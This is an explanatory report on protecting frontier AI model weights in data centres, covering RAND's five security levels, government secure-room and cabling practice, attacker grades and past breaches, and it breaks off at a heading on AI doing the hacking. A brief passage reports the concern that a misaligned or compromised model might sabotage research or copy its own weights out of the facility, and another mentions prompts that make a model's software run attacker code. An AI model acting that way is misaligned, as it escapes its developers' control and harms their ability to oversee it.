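# Secure data centres for frontier AI: what Security Level 4 requires and why prototypes are built early

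## What is stored in an AI data centre and who might steal it

A secure data centre for frontier AI is built to stop intruders, including foreign intelligence services, from stealing or tampering with frontier models, meaning those that match or beat the best of their time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and run them for users in buildings full of specialised chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, and judged that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand an advanced state. Much of the discussion uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that the American research organisation RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Security Level 4 is the second highest of these.

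A cluster is a group of AI chips wired together to work as one machine. A prototype secure cluster is a small working facility for testing high-security methods on real AI work. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, Intelligence Security Lab is one of the groups developing such clusters.

### The weights and the machines that hold them

A model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the instructions for calculating with them, called the architecture. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference defines the architecture as essentially the order and layout of the mathematical operations. Training sets the weights. A program shows the model some text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which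 chips multiply the user's input by many tables of weights in turn to produce an answer.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so the example here is an open model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Most of the weights are stored in four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision make up the rest. At sixteen bits per weight, a common format in training, the model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

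A frontier model's weights don't fit on a single chip, so engineers split them over many accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. An accelerator is usually a graphics processor (GPU) with its own fast memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's deployment report, describes the model running on two servers with eight H200s each, which together have about 2.26 terabytes of accelerator memory. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

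Accelerators sit inside a host, an ordinary server with its own processor and operating system. The host loads the weights from a storage system, sends the accelerators their work and collects the results. Each accelerator holds only a slice of the model, so very fast links connect them to let them keep exchanging partial results. Other networks lead to storage and, where the model serves the public, to the internet. Administrators usually have a separate management network for restarting and updating machines, and IAPS points out that a thief could also send weights out through it. Nearly every device on these networks also runs firmware, the built-in software that starts the device and controls it beneath any operating system. An attacker's changes to firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of everything above it.

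Encryption protects stored files by scrambling them with a key, a secret number short enough to write on a slip of paper. A thief needs both the file and its key to read it. But the chips must use unencrypted data to run a model. Anthropic's paper states that the computation requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, therefore calls for tamper protection around accelerator memory, where the data is unencrypted during computation.

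### From the training run to the public service

A model's weights start as random numbers in the memory of a training cluster. During training, the hosts periodically save a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a machine failure does not destroy weeks of work. A long run can leave many checkpoints, and anyone with administrator rights over the storage can read them unless the developer encrypts them.

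The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes a representative sequence of training stages: a long first run on general data, a middle stage on conversations and code, a stage of imitating good examples, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. For the smaller Laguna model, someone outside the core team ran the early imitation stages with tools shared across the company, and any researcher there can repeat or adapt a run. This is convenient for research, but it also suggests that a login stolen from any one of many employees might be enough to start a job that loads the weights.

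Reinforcement learning quickly adds copies of the weights. The model has to attempt tasks while it is still learning, so one group of machines trains it while another runs it, and both need up-to-date weights. The two groups store the weights differently. *WeightBridge* (2026), on software for moving weights between them, describes how equivalent weights can differ in shape, order, packing and number format.

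The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, spread the work of training its coding model over two continents. After every training step, the training cluster uploaded the latest changes to shared commercial cloud storage. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe, run with a partner company, Fireworks AI, each downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full trillion-parameter model. Tests of the model's progress needed further copies, which Cursor sent from one region to another. The arrangement let Cursor use chips wherever it could find them and was not careless by commercial standards, but it leaves a security team with complete working copies to protect in several places, some of them on machines that a partner helps to run.

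Cursor's engineers also found that the changes from one step compressed to a few gigabytes. A model's size may therefore give less protection against a thief who already has one version and needs only the later updates, which are far easier to smuggle out than the whole file.

Researchers also need the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as work that requires direct access to them. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

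Finally, the developer offers the model to the public through many replicas, each a group of accelerators with a complete set of weights, sometimes in buildings that other companies own. Users receive answers but have no access to the weights. Technicians who can open the racks are much better placed to reach the weights, as is anyone who controls the host's software.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could get in, and each extra program, account or copy of the data adds to it. One method of theft that RAND catalogued is to find a less secure copy of the data. For the highest security level, Thiergart advised radically reducing the complexity of the whole system, which would rule out much of what the training reports describe as normal practice.

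### What a thief gains and still lacks

According to RAND, a thief who has the file of weights also needs the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a piece of a word, and a thousand make about 750 words). That is far less than the cost of training a model, which RAND cited as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also avoids the research and data collection.

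Computing power is a low barrier to running one copy of a model, since two servers were enough for Kimi K3. Running a model well or at scale takes more. The cloud vendor Spheron, in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), quotes the model's documentation as recommending 64 or more accelerators. A state that wanted a stolen model to do the work of thousands of researchers would need far more, and its supply of chips would limit how much it gained from the theft.

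A developer can monitor how customers use its service and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot do either with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, only adjusts the weights, and Thiergart noted that a thief can remove it. Nobody can recall the file once it is stolen. RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

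Stolen model weights lose value fast, and they do not give the thief the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace held, a rival could match a two-year-old stolen model with an eighth of the computing that went into it. The newest models therefore need the strongest protection, and a thief has reason to steal again.

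### Theft, sabotage and the loss of ideas

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists theft alongside other harms: the compromise of sensitive data that AI systems process, attempts to change a system's behaviour or disrupt its service, and breaches caused by autonomous AI agents working inside the system.

A saboteur could do harm without removing anything from the building, by corrupting the training data, altering the weights or damaging the cooling. Limits on outgoing data therefore help a lot against theft but do almost nothing against sabotage. Thiergart warned in a talk that covert sabotage might at first have only a gradual effect, as a model underperforms and wastes its developer's resources. In the same talk, Thiergart responded to the objection that securing American models matters less if China is catching up anyway, arguing that sabotage becomes more tempting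 when the race is close because a developer set back at the wrong moment might never recover.

Research ideas are harder to protect than files, because a valuable training method can amount to a few lines of code and an engineer can give it away in conversation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen weight file provides a usable model at once, while a stolen idea helps a rival with chips, data and engineers to build better models for several generations. Securing the weight file does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers that another company's model gives. US agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on an industrial scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

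RAND still concentrated on weights, for two reasons. First, a single file of weights holds the product of the whole investment in computing, data and research. Second, weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. A terabyte of weights is too much for anyone to memorise. Fewer people need to handle the weights than need to know the architecture, and most people who use the weights can do so through an interface that never exposes them. Training data, by contrast, often comes from public sources.

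A model file's large size makes it harder to steal over a monitored network, but does little to stop someone who can reach the machine, copy the file and walk out. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold all of Kimi K3. Size therefore helps defenders only if they also control the building's doors, its staff and what the staff carry.

### Who might try

IAPS names China and Russia as the kind of sophisticated adversary likely to be tempted to steal from an AI data centre. RAND collected figures on the resources states devote to hacking in general. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, a director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spent between $400 million and $800 million. These figures cover whole programmes, and it is unknown how much a state would direct at a single AI company. RAND's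 scale of attackers also includes criminals and lone amateurs, who have fewer methods available.

RAND catalogued 38 attack methods in nine groups, and many involve no hacking in the usual sense. Some rely on insiders, people such as employees or contractors who already have access. A state can bribe or blackmail an insider, or get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about some of the more exotic techniques but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Attackers can also work through the supply chain, meaning the companies that make and deliver the hardware and software. IAPS describes tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation.

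The most drastic defence is an air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the outside world. It suits training better than a commercial service, since customers have to reach the model online. Air-gapped systems are still exposed through the software and replacement parts that staff bring in, and RAND's list of attack methods includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat the model itself as a distinct kind of insider threat. If its aims diverged from its developer's, or an attacker had compromised it, it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the facility. Their draft has no measures aimed specifically at this threat, but they expect much of the protection against states to work against it too.

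## Secure rooms and classified networks before AI, to 2023

The US government developed most of the methods for protecting an AI data centre from spies, originally to protect paper files, conversations and ordinary computers. They cover rooms, stray signals, cables and cloud computing. Thiergart and colleagues base much of their draft Level 5 standard on these methods, but give the government inspector's role to a company's own security chief.

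### Inside a SCIF

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building for the most closely held US intelligence. Agencies divide this intelligence into compartments so that even people with high clearances see only what their jobs require. In May 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the governing directive, ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. It allows agencies to store, process, use or discuss compartmented information only in an accredited SCIF. According to the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), this rule does not apply to ordinary Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information.

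ODNI's companion standard ICS 705-1, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets out what the room must achieve. The perimeter includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, doors and windows. Builders must join the walls, floor and ceiling solidly to each other and may not anchor a wall to a raised floor or false ceiling. Any break-in must leave visible damage, even in the space above the ceiling tiles.

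The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the building manual that goes with the directive, usually calls for walls of three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with insulation inside, staggered seams and sealant along the top and bottom. If secret material stays out in the room and nothing else protects the surrounding area, builders add steel mesh or plywood. A vault requires eight inches of reinforced concrete.

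The walls must also keep people outside from overhearing conversations. Under Sound Group 3, the lower of two grades, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers need Sound Group 4, at which even a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible from outside. These grades protect against accidental overhearing, not listening devices. A room where staff lock everything away and never discuss secrets needs no soundproofing. An AI developer might also omit soundproofing if it wanted to protect only its model weights, but would need it to protect research ideas too.

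Every duct, pipe and cable makes a hole in the perimeter, so builders limit their number and seal the wall around them. Electricity should enter at a single point. Unless it is very narrow, a duct opening of more than 96 square inches, roughly ten inches by ten, needs steel bars or a grille, plus a hatch for inspecting them.

Alarms protect the room when nobody is inside. A door switch must trigger before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. To test the motion sensors, an inspector takes four steps at one step per second, pauses, and repeats this around the room. The alarm must sound in at least three of every four trials. If there is more than one false alarm in 30 days, the operator must investigate.

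Inside the United States, guards then have 15 minutes to arrive if staff have locked all secret material in approved safes (closed storage), and five minutes if material stays out in the room (open storage). The accrediting official can extend the five minutes to 15 if the room has "security in depth", meaning at least one further layer around it, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates. Staff cannot lock running servers in a safe, so a data hall would most naturally count as open storage. Without outer layers, its guards would have to be on the site or very close to it.

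### Accreditation, time and cost

A finished room becomes a SCIF only when an accrediting official approves it, and that official takes part from the start. A military unit must first show that it needs the room and that no existing SCIF meets the need. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the official must approve before the building contract is awarded. US companies do the work with US citizens or permanent residents, and the official must approve safeguards for any exceptions. After the inspections, the manager submits the plan, a long checklist on the building and its procedures, and a separate form on stray signals.

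In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's advice to landlords, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) wrote that accreditation usually takes 12 to 18 months and that upgrading an old SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it. Their advice concerns what they describe as a major overhaul of ICD 705 in 2025, with stricter rules on shielding, but it is unclear whether this overhaul took place. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes changes to other directives from early 2025 but only the 2010 version of ICD 705. However, the list's SCIF entries are old and still include a 2012 edition of the building manual, which later editions have replaced.

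Public cost figures are rough. In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, Spangler and Adler estimated that security enhancements across the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. Both have decades of experience in government security, but they gave no breakdown. They blamed officials who enforce every item on the checklist without asking how likely the threat is. They also complained that agencies are reluctant to share SCIFs, although ICD 705 requires them to accept any SCIF that meets the standard without a waiver.

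The National Security Agency began building a data centre in Utah in 2011. Construction cost about $1.5 billion, and the site was designed to draw 65 megawatts of power. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that ten electrical failures in 13 months had destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year. The $1.5 billion covers the whole site, so the share spent on security can't be worked out from it.

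### Stray signals

Electronic equipment gives off signals as it works. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Introduction of Emanation Protection Policy* (2025) covers both radiated signals, which spread through the surroundings, and conducted signals, which travel along wires and other materials. The signals can be electromagnetic, magnetic or acoustic. Some vary with the data the machine is processing, so a spy with a sensitive receiver may be able to recover part of that data without touching the machine. TEMPEST is the name for the US rules and methods against this.

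Shielding encloses the equipment in metal. When a radio wave hits a conducting sheet, it drives electric currents in the metal, which reflect most of the wave and turn much of the rest into heat. The sheet has to be continuous because waves leak through gaps. *Secure Design* (2026), a guide by the architecture firm emersion DESIGN, describes a six-sided boundary of foil-backed plasterboard or similar material, with every piece in electrical contact with the next.

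A power cable could carry signals through this shield, so builders fit a filter where it enters. The filter lets the slowly alternating mains current through but blocks faster signals. The computers' power draw can also reveal information, because it rises and falls with their work. Power conditioning equipment between the computers and the outside supply smooths out these changes, so that someone measuring the line outside learns little. Metal pipes could also carry signals through the shield, and installers can ground them or insert a section that does not conduct.

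Many SCIFs have no shield. A government specialist reviews each plan and decides whether the room needs one. Signals weaken with distance, so a room deep inside a large guarded site may be safe without a shield. ODNI advises fitting any shielding during construction, because it costs significantly more to add later. Builders can also struggle to tell which specification applies. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, reports growing confusion in the industry over ICD 705 and NSA 94-106, a separate specification for shielded rooms. Private companies face a further difficulty because the government classifies TEMPEST weaknesses and recommended countermeasures when they relate to a known location.

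For an AI developer, stray signals are a greater threat to encryption keys than to model weights. At an illustrative rate of one kilobyte per second, a spy would need about 44 years to recover 1.4 terabytes of weights, but only a fraction of a second to recover a typical 32-byte key. The spy would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but that may be much easier to get.

### Protected cables

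Classified data often has to travel between secure rooms. It can be encrypted, or it can be sent unencrypted through a protected distribution system, a pipe or duct that makes tampering easy to notice. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets policy for US classified networks, gives the rules for these systems in *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), also known as CNSSI 7003. The committee emphasises detecting attempts to get in more than preventing them.

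Where the surroundings are already well controlled, a plain metal or plastic pipe may be enough. Elsewhere the installer has five options:

- A hardened carrier is a steel pipe or duct with permanently sealed joints, usually an inch clear of the wall so that an inspector can see all sides of it.
- A buried carrier lies at least a metre underground, with concrete around it in places of medium threat.
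- A suspended carrier hangs at least five metres up between buildings, with lighting at night.
- An alarmed carrier has sensors, and guards who can respond within 15 minutes.
- A continuously viewed carrier is under observation day and night.

The sensors suit places that inspectors cannot easily see. A June 2026 Defense Department checklist, in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), still refers to the 2015 rules and recommends an alarmed carrier for unencrypted lines above suspended ceilings.

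All this takes a lot of labour. For the most sensitive data, someone has to walk the whole length of an ordinary carrier at random times, twice a day in a low-threat area and four times a day in a medium-threat one. Inspectors also carry out technical inspections one to four times a year. They check the seals, open the boxes and, where they have the equipment, compare the line's electrical behaviour with earlier measurements to detect anything attached to it.

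Encryption needs no patrols and works over any distance, but it depends on good key management and trustworthy devices. CNSS prefers it for links between sites, requires it wherever the route crosses an area that nobody controls, and advises against protected cables in high-threat locations. The draft Level 5 standard calls for both encryption and protected cables on traffic that leaves the secure area around the weights.

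### Classified clouds

The Defense Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 6, the highest grade, is for information classified up to Secret. The provider must use cleared staff and separate infrastructure that connects to classified networks instead of the public internet.

Its security rules come largely from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue has more than a thousand entries, called controls and enhancements, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation decides which commands. Another allows only approved software to run, and the organisation decides how often to review the list of approved software.

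FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, selects its controls from this catalogue. Its High baseline has more than 400 controls and covers unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm. CNSSI 1253 sets out which controls apply to national security systems, which include classified networks. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Impact Level 6 incorporates both. Approval at this level is therefore evidence of broad and careful security work, but two approved clouds can still differ considerably because much depends on how each provider settles the details that the controls leave open.

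Amazon opened a cloud for the intelligence agencies in 2014 and a Secret one in 2017, and Microsoft runs clouds at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud with no internet connection, after 18 months of work, so that cloud must have accelerators. The model answered questions there but did not learn from the agencies' files.

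Accelerators were used for classified work before that, outside the commercial clouds. The Sierra supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had 17,280 Nvidia GPUs and moved to classified work in 2019. So there is no basic obstacle to running thousands of accelerators under strict security.

### How these defences have failed

In 2008 malicious software spread through classified and unclassified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that it had started with an infected flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The classified network was separate from the internet, but people carried files between the two on portable drives, and the controls on those drives failed. The Defense Department then banned flash drives for more than a year.

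Air gaps have also failed to prevent sabotage. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. The plant's screening of incoming files and equipment did not catch the program, and its monitoring did not reveal the cause of the damage for months.

The most relevant insider case for AI is probably the 2016 theft of CIA hacking tools by Joshua Schulte, a software engineer with a clearance, who took them from an isolated network inside the agency. A CIA task force reported in 2017 that the theft amounted to at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The upper estimate is comfortably larger than the whole of the AI model Kimi K3. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material about a year later. The task force found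 that staff had shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable media and that nobody was monitoring what users did on the network.

Nobody had to break through a wall in any of these cases, which suggests that a developer who built a perfect SCIF but neglected portable drives, administrator accounts and monitoring would remain badly exposed. The cases don't prove that the walls and shields work, since governments seldom disclose a successful burglary or interception.

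### What does not transfer easily

Power and cooling are the most obvious difficulty. Many ordinary server racks draw less than ten kilowatts, while Nvidia's 2024 design with 72 accelerators in one rack draws about 120 and needs liquid cooling. The coolant pipes and heavy power lines must pass through a perimeter whose designers want as few openings as possible, and any filter on a power line must carry the line's full load. The largest AI campuses are on the scale of a gigawatt, about 15 times the Utah site's 65 megawatts.

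AI hardware also breaks down often. Meta reported in 2024 that a 54-day stretch of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption about every half hour. Software can handle many interruptions, but technicians still have to replace parts, and the technicians who know the equipment best often work for its manufacturer. In a SCIF, maintenance workers without the right clearance need an escort. An official also has to recertify a protected cable route after any modification.

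Researchers change their code every day, often to test ideas they abandon the same day. In classified systems, officials have traditionally approved a known configuration and reviewed significant changes to it. To preserve some of the researchers' freedom, the draft Level 5 standard would let them experiment on a wider isolated network but allow only tested and signed code to run next to the weights. This would still be a big change for a company where many researchers can start training runs themselves.

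The rules also suit a workforce that AI companies do not have, because US security clearances are generally open only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens. Even so, a developer that admitted only cleared citizens to its secure area would probably shut out many of the people who build its models.

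## The five security levels, 2023 to 2024

Governments usually decide how well to protect a room by how secret its contents are. Model weights have no official classification, so RAND's researchers instead graded attackers by the people, time and money behind them, then estimated what a developer would need to stop each grade.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final version in May 2024. The interim report listed 40 ways to steal model weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and the final version lists 38. Sella Nevo, the lead author, told VentureBeat that the models of 2023 were not the main worry. Nevo thought it plausible that models would matter a great deal to national security within two years.

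RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six more worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press reports.

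A method of attack went on the list if the researchers found evidence that someone had used it for real. It also qualified if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely. The 38 methods fall into nine groups:

- Running unauthorised code (four methods), by exploiting flaws in software.
- Compromising existing credentials (four), for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password.
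- Undermining the access control system (four), for example through a deliberate backdoor in a security product.
- Bypassing the main security system (three), for example through a badly configured server.
- Attacks specific to AI (five), such as a prompt that makes the software around a model run an attacker's code.
- Unusual access to data or networks (three), including wiretaps and the stray signals that TEMPEST rules address.
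- Unauthorised physical access (seven), from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site.
- Supply chain attacks (three), through equipment, software or vendors.
- Human intelligence (five), including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

Each group can offer its own route to the weights, so excellent software security does not make up for a technician who takes bribes.

The experts then estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Finally, the researchers used the scores and further rounds of comment to sort defensive measures into five levels.

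### The five grades of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each grade's definition describes a team, and an operation belongs to that grade if it is about as capable as the team or less capable.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
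| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
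| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state powers |

OC3 also covers insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grievance. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

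The OC grades rate individual operations rather than the countries that run them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. A facility might therefore stop a state's routine attempts but fail to stop the same state if its leaders made the theft a top priority.

The budgets can also mislead because they cover only the specific operation. A new way to take over a Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the full price of the tools needed to break it.

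### What each level claims

The security levels match the attackers one for one, but the strength of the claim varies:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

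RAND attached no percentages to "likely", "plausibly" or "most". The word "most" matters a great deal at SL4 because states can repeat OC4 operations. If, to use invented figures, a facility stopped 95% of these operations and faced ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. A facility could therefore meet SL4 and still have its weights stolen.

The claim for SL5 is weaker still. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to put all its measures in place.

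All five levels cover the theft of weights but not sabotage, and the analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against it.

### Why SL4 differs in kind from SL3

Each method of attack has a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The experts assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus the specific defence the method is meant to defeat. Success meant real progress towards stealing the weights, not necessarily completing the theft. The scores therefore describe attackers' capabilities and do not give the odds of stealing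 weights from an SL4 facility.

Two of the methods show how the threat changes:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Candidate placement | 1 (up to 20%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Criminal groups can find individual zero-days, and RAND gave OC3 a score of 4 for that, but a large supply is harder to get. An attacker with one zero-day may get through one barrier and be stuck at the next, while an attacker with many can break through several. RAND therefore suggests two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts disagreed widely about zero-days at scale, so the scores for that capability are less solid than most.

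Candidate placement means getting an agent hired by the target. At OC3, a developer has to worry about skilled outsiders without access and insiders without much skill or money. A state that places a candidate combines inside access with skill and money. Its agent has a job and a badge, and 100 professionals can supply the tools, advise on which systems to approach and attack from outside at the same time. Checks designed to detect disgruntled employees may miss an agent trained to appear contented.

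RAND's rule was to introduce defences against a method at the lowest level where the matching attacker scores above 1. By that rule, defences against zero-days at scale begin at SL3 and have to become much stronger at SL4, while defences against placed candidates begin only at SL4. The scores put seven other methods in the same position as candidate placement:

- intentional backdoors in access control products
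- model extraction, which means reconstructing a model through its public interface
- side-channel attacks, including the reading of stray signals
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-in
- using leverage over the organisation as a whole

Military takeover passes the threshold only at OC5.

A company can solve few of these problems by buying better security software. At the most critical points of an SL4 system, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware and wants protection built into specialised hardware.

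### What a benchmark is

Each level has a definition, which states an outcome, and a benchmark, which lists the measures in a sample system that RAND's experts judged to be roughly the minimum for that outcome. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it and is meant for five settings: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, offering models to the public, and installing them on another organisation's premises. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company co-author Dan Lahav runs, also describes the benchmarks as only roughly achieving each level.

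RAND wrote that the security levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it did not provide for inspection or certification. It has since written a separate standard for SL3. A company that claims SL4 may mean that it has every measure on the list, or that it believes it could stop most OC4 operations. These claims differ because a company could implement every measure weakly and fail against a real attacker, or omit a measure and do as well by other means.

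General security frameworks, such as NIST's, increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepted that this works when a company is mostly risking its own money. But if a theft could harm the public, governments need a way to compare one company's "strong security" with another's. A concrete list of requirements makes this easier, but a security team may focus on the list and miss weaknesses specific to its own systems.

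RAND left it to others to judge which models need which level of protection. It advised developers to generally get one level working well before spending heavily on the next. A developer that expects to need several levels within a few years should identify the slowest measures from the higher ones and start on them in parallel. New buildings and specialised hardware are obvious candidates.

### Similar names on other scales

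Several older or unrelated scales also have a fourth grade, and a supplier's brochure may not make clear which one it means.

- ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. Its SL4 is its top level, for attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. The controls of a data centre's cooling plant could meet it without any protection for the weights.
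- Anthropic's ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, comes from the company's own policy for increasingly dangerous models. The ASL scale links a model's capabilities to safeguards against misuse as well as theft.
- Impact Level 4, on the US Defense Department's scale for cloud services, is for controlled but unclassified information, so it sits well below the Secret-level clouds at Impact Level 6.
- The Uptime Institute's Tier IV describes a data centre that keeps running when any single piece of power or cooling equipment fails. It concerns breakdowns, not spies.

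In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a second set of RAND levels, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), for research ideas. They also renamed the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, with the W standing for weights. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time. Most other writing still uses "SL" for the weight levels.

### Averaged opinion and determined states

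The feasibility scores are summaries of expert opinion, not measurements. RAND called them a "center of mass" of the experts' views, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so a single score may rest on a few people's views. Experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for the categories that SL4 and SL5 depend on.

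When it set the scores, RAND discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done. It also published real examples for most of the methods. Public cases alone would have been a worse guide to what states can do, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Partly for this reason, RAND thought its scores might well be too low.

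The experts also disagreed about the levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but argued over details of SL3. On the higher levels, one view was that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while some experts said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut this number drastically, perhaps to the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

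Past breaches support the pessimists. US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft all invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches. A model in use is also harder to protect than a file that is locked away. RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

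This is a good argument against calling any facility state-proof, but RAND does not define any security level that way. A defence that forces a state to use one of the few OC5 operations it can mount still protects the weights from many cheaper attempts. Delaying a theft also helps, because a stolen model loses value quickly. The pessimists' point matters if a developer treats an SL4 or SL5 label as permission to stop planning for a theft.

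### When AI does the hacking

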